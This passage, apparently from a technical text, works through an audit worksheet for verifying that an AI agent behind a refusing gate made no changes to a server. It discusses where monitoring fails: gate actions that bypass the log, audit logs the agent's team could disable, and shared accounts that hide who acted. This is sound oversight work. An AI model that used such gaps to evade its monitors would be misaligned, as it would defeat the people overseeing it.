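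| Policy and version | N-1, version 1: the gate refuses every proposal, and every change to a protected resource comes from an identified person or program other than the agent. The protected resources are the server's files, configuration, services and outgoing connections. The policy excludes the gate's log and queue and the agent's connection to its model provider. |
| Scope | All the agent's proposals, and all file writes, configuration changes, service restarts and outgoing connections on the server, from 09:00 to 18:00 on 2 November 2026. The agent stops at 17:00. |
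| Records and writers | Gate log (the team that runs the agent); copies of the agent's tool calls (the model provider); system audit log of writes and restarts (the infrastructure team); connection log (the network team) |
| Decision rule | **Supported** if the last three records are complete, every tool call has a matching refusal, and every change has an authenticated source other than the agent. **Contradicted** if an authentic record shows that a proposal ran or that the agent, or a program it started, made a change. **Undecidable** otherwise. |
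| Out of reach | Delays to other programs, changes after 18:00, and what people did because they had read the proposals |

The policy has to exclude the gate's queue, because each refusal adds to it, and the connection to the model provider, because the agent needs it to make proposals. These exclusions make the claim much narrower than "no effects" even before the auditor reads any records.

The company cannot rely on the gate's log alone. The team that runs the agent also writes this log, so the coverage result applies. Giving the gate to another team would make its log more trustworthy, but the log would still miss any action that bypassed the gate. The infrastructure team's audit log can help only if the agent's team lacks the administrator rights to alter it or switch it off. A state diff could supplement these records, but it does not identify who made a change.

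Suppose the records show 212 file writes, all by a backup program, and one restart by an engineer under her own account. If the records are complete and every tool call has a refusal, the verdict is "supported". It remains "supported" even if the engineer restarted the service because she had read the agent's blocked request, since the policy's only test for a change is who made it.

If she had used an account that the agent could also use, the restart would be undecidable, like the fourth email. Ten minutes of missing audit data would also make the claim undecidable, unless another complete record covered the gap. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a successful search that finds nothing from a search that fails. An auditor who finds no writes between 14:00 and 14:10 has to know whether the logger was working.

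The company might instead want to claim noninterference for anyone who reads the server's files. It can write this policy in the worksheet, but the four records cannot support it, because the same logs can come from a server where the claim is true or from one where it is false. The toy gate with and without the clean-up program had the same problem. By the reasoning in Zhao's lemma, a sound rule that uses only those logs must return "undecidable". To support the claim, the company would have to add evidence about the server's software to its records.
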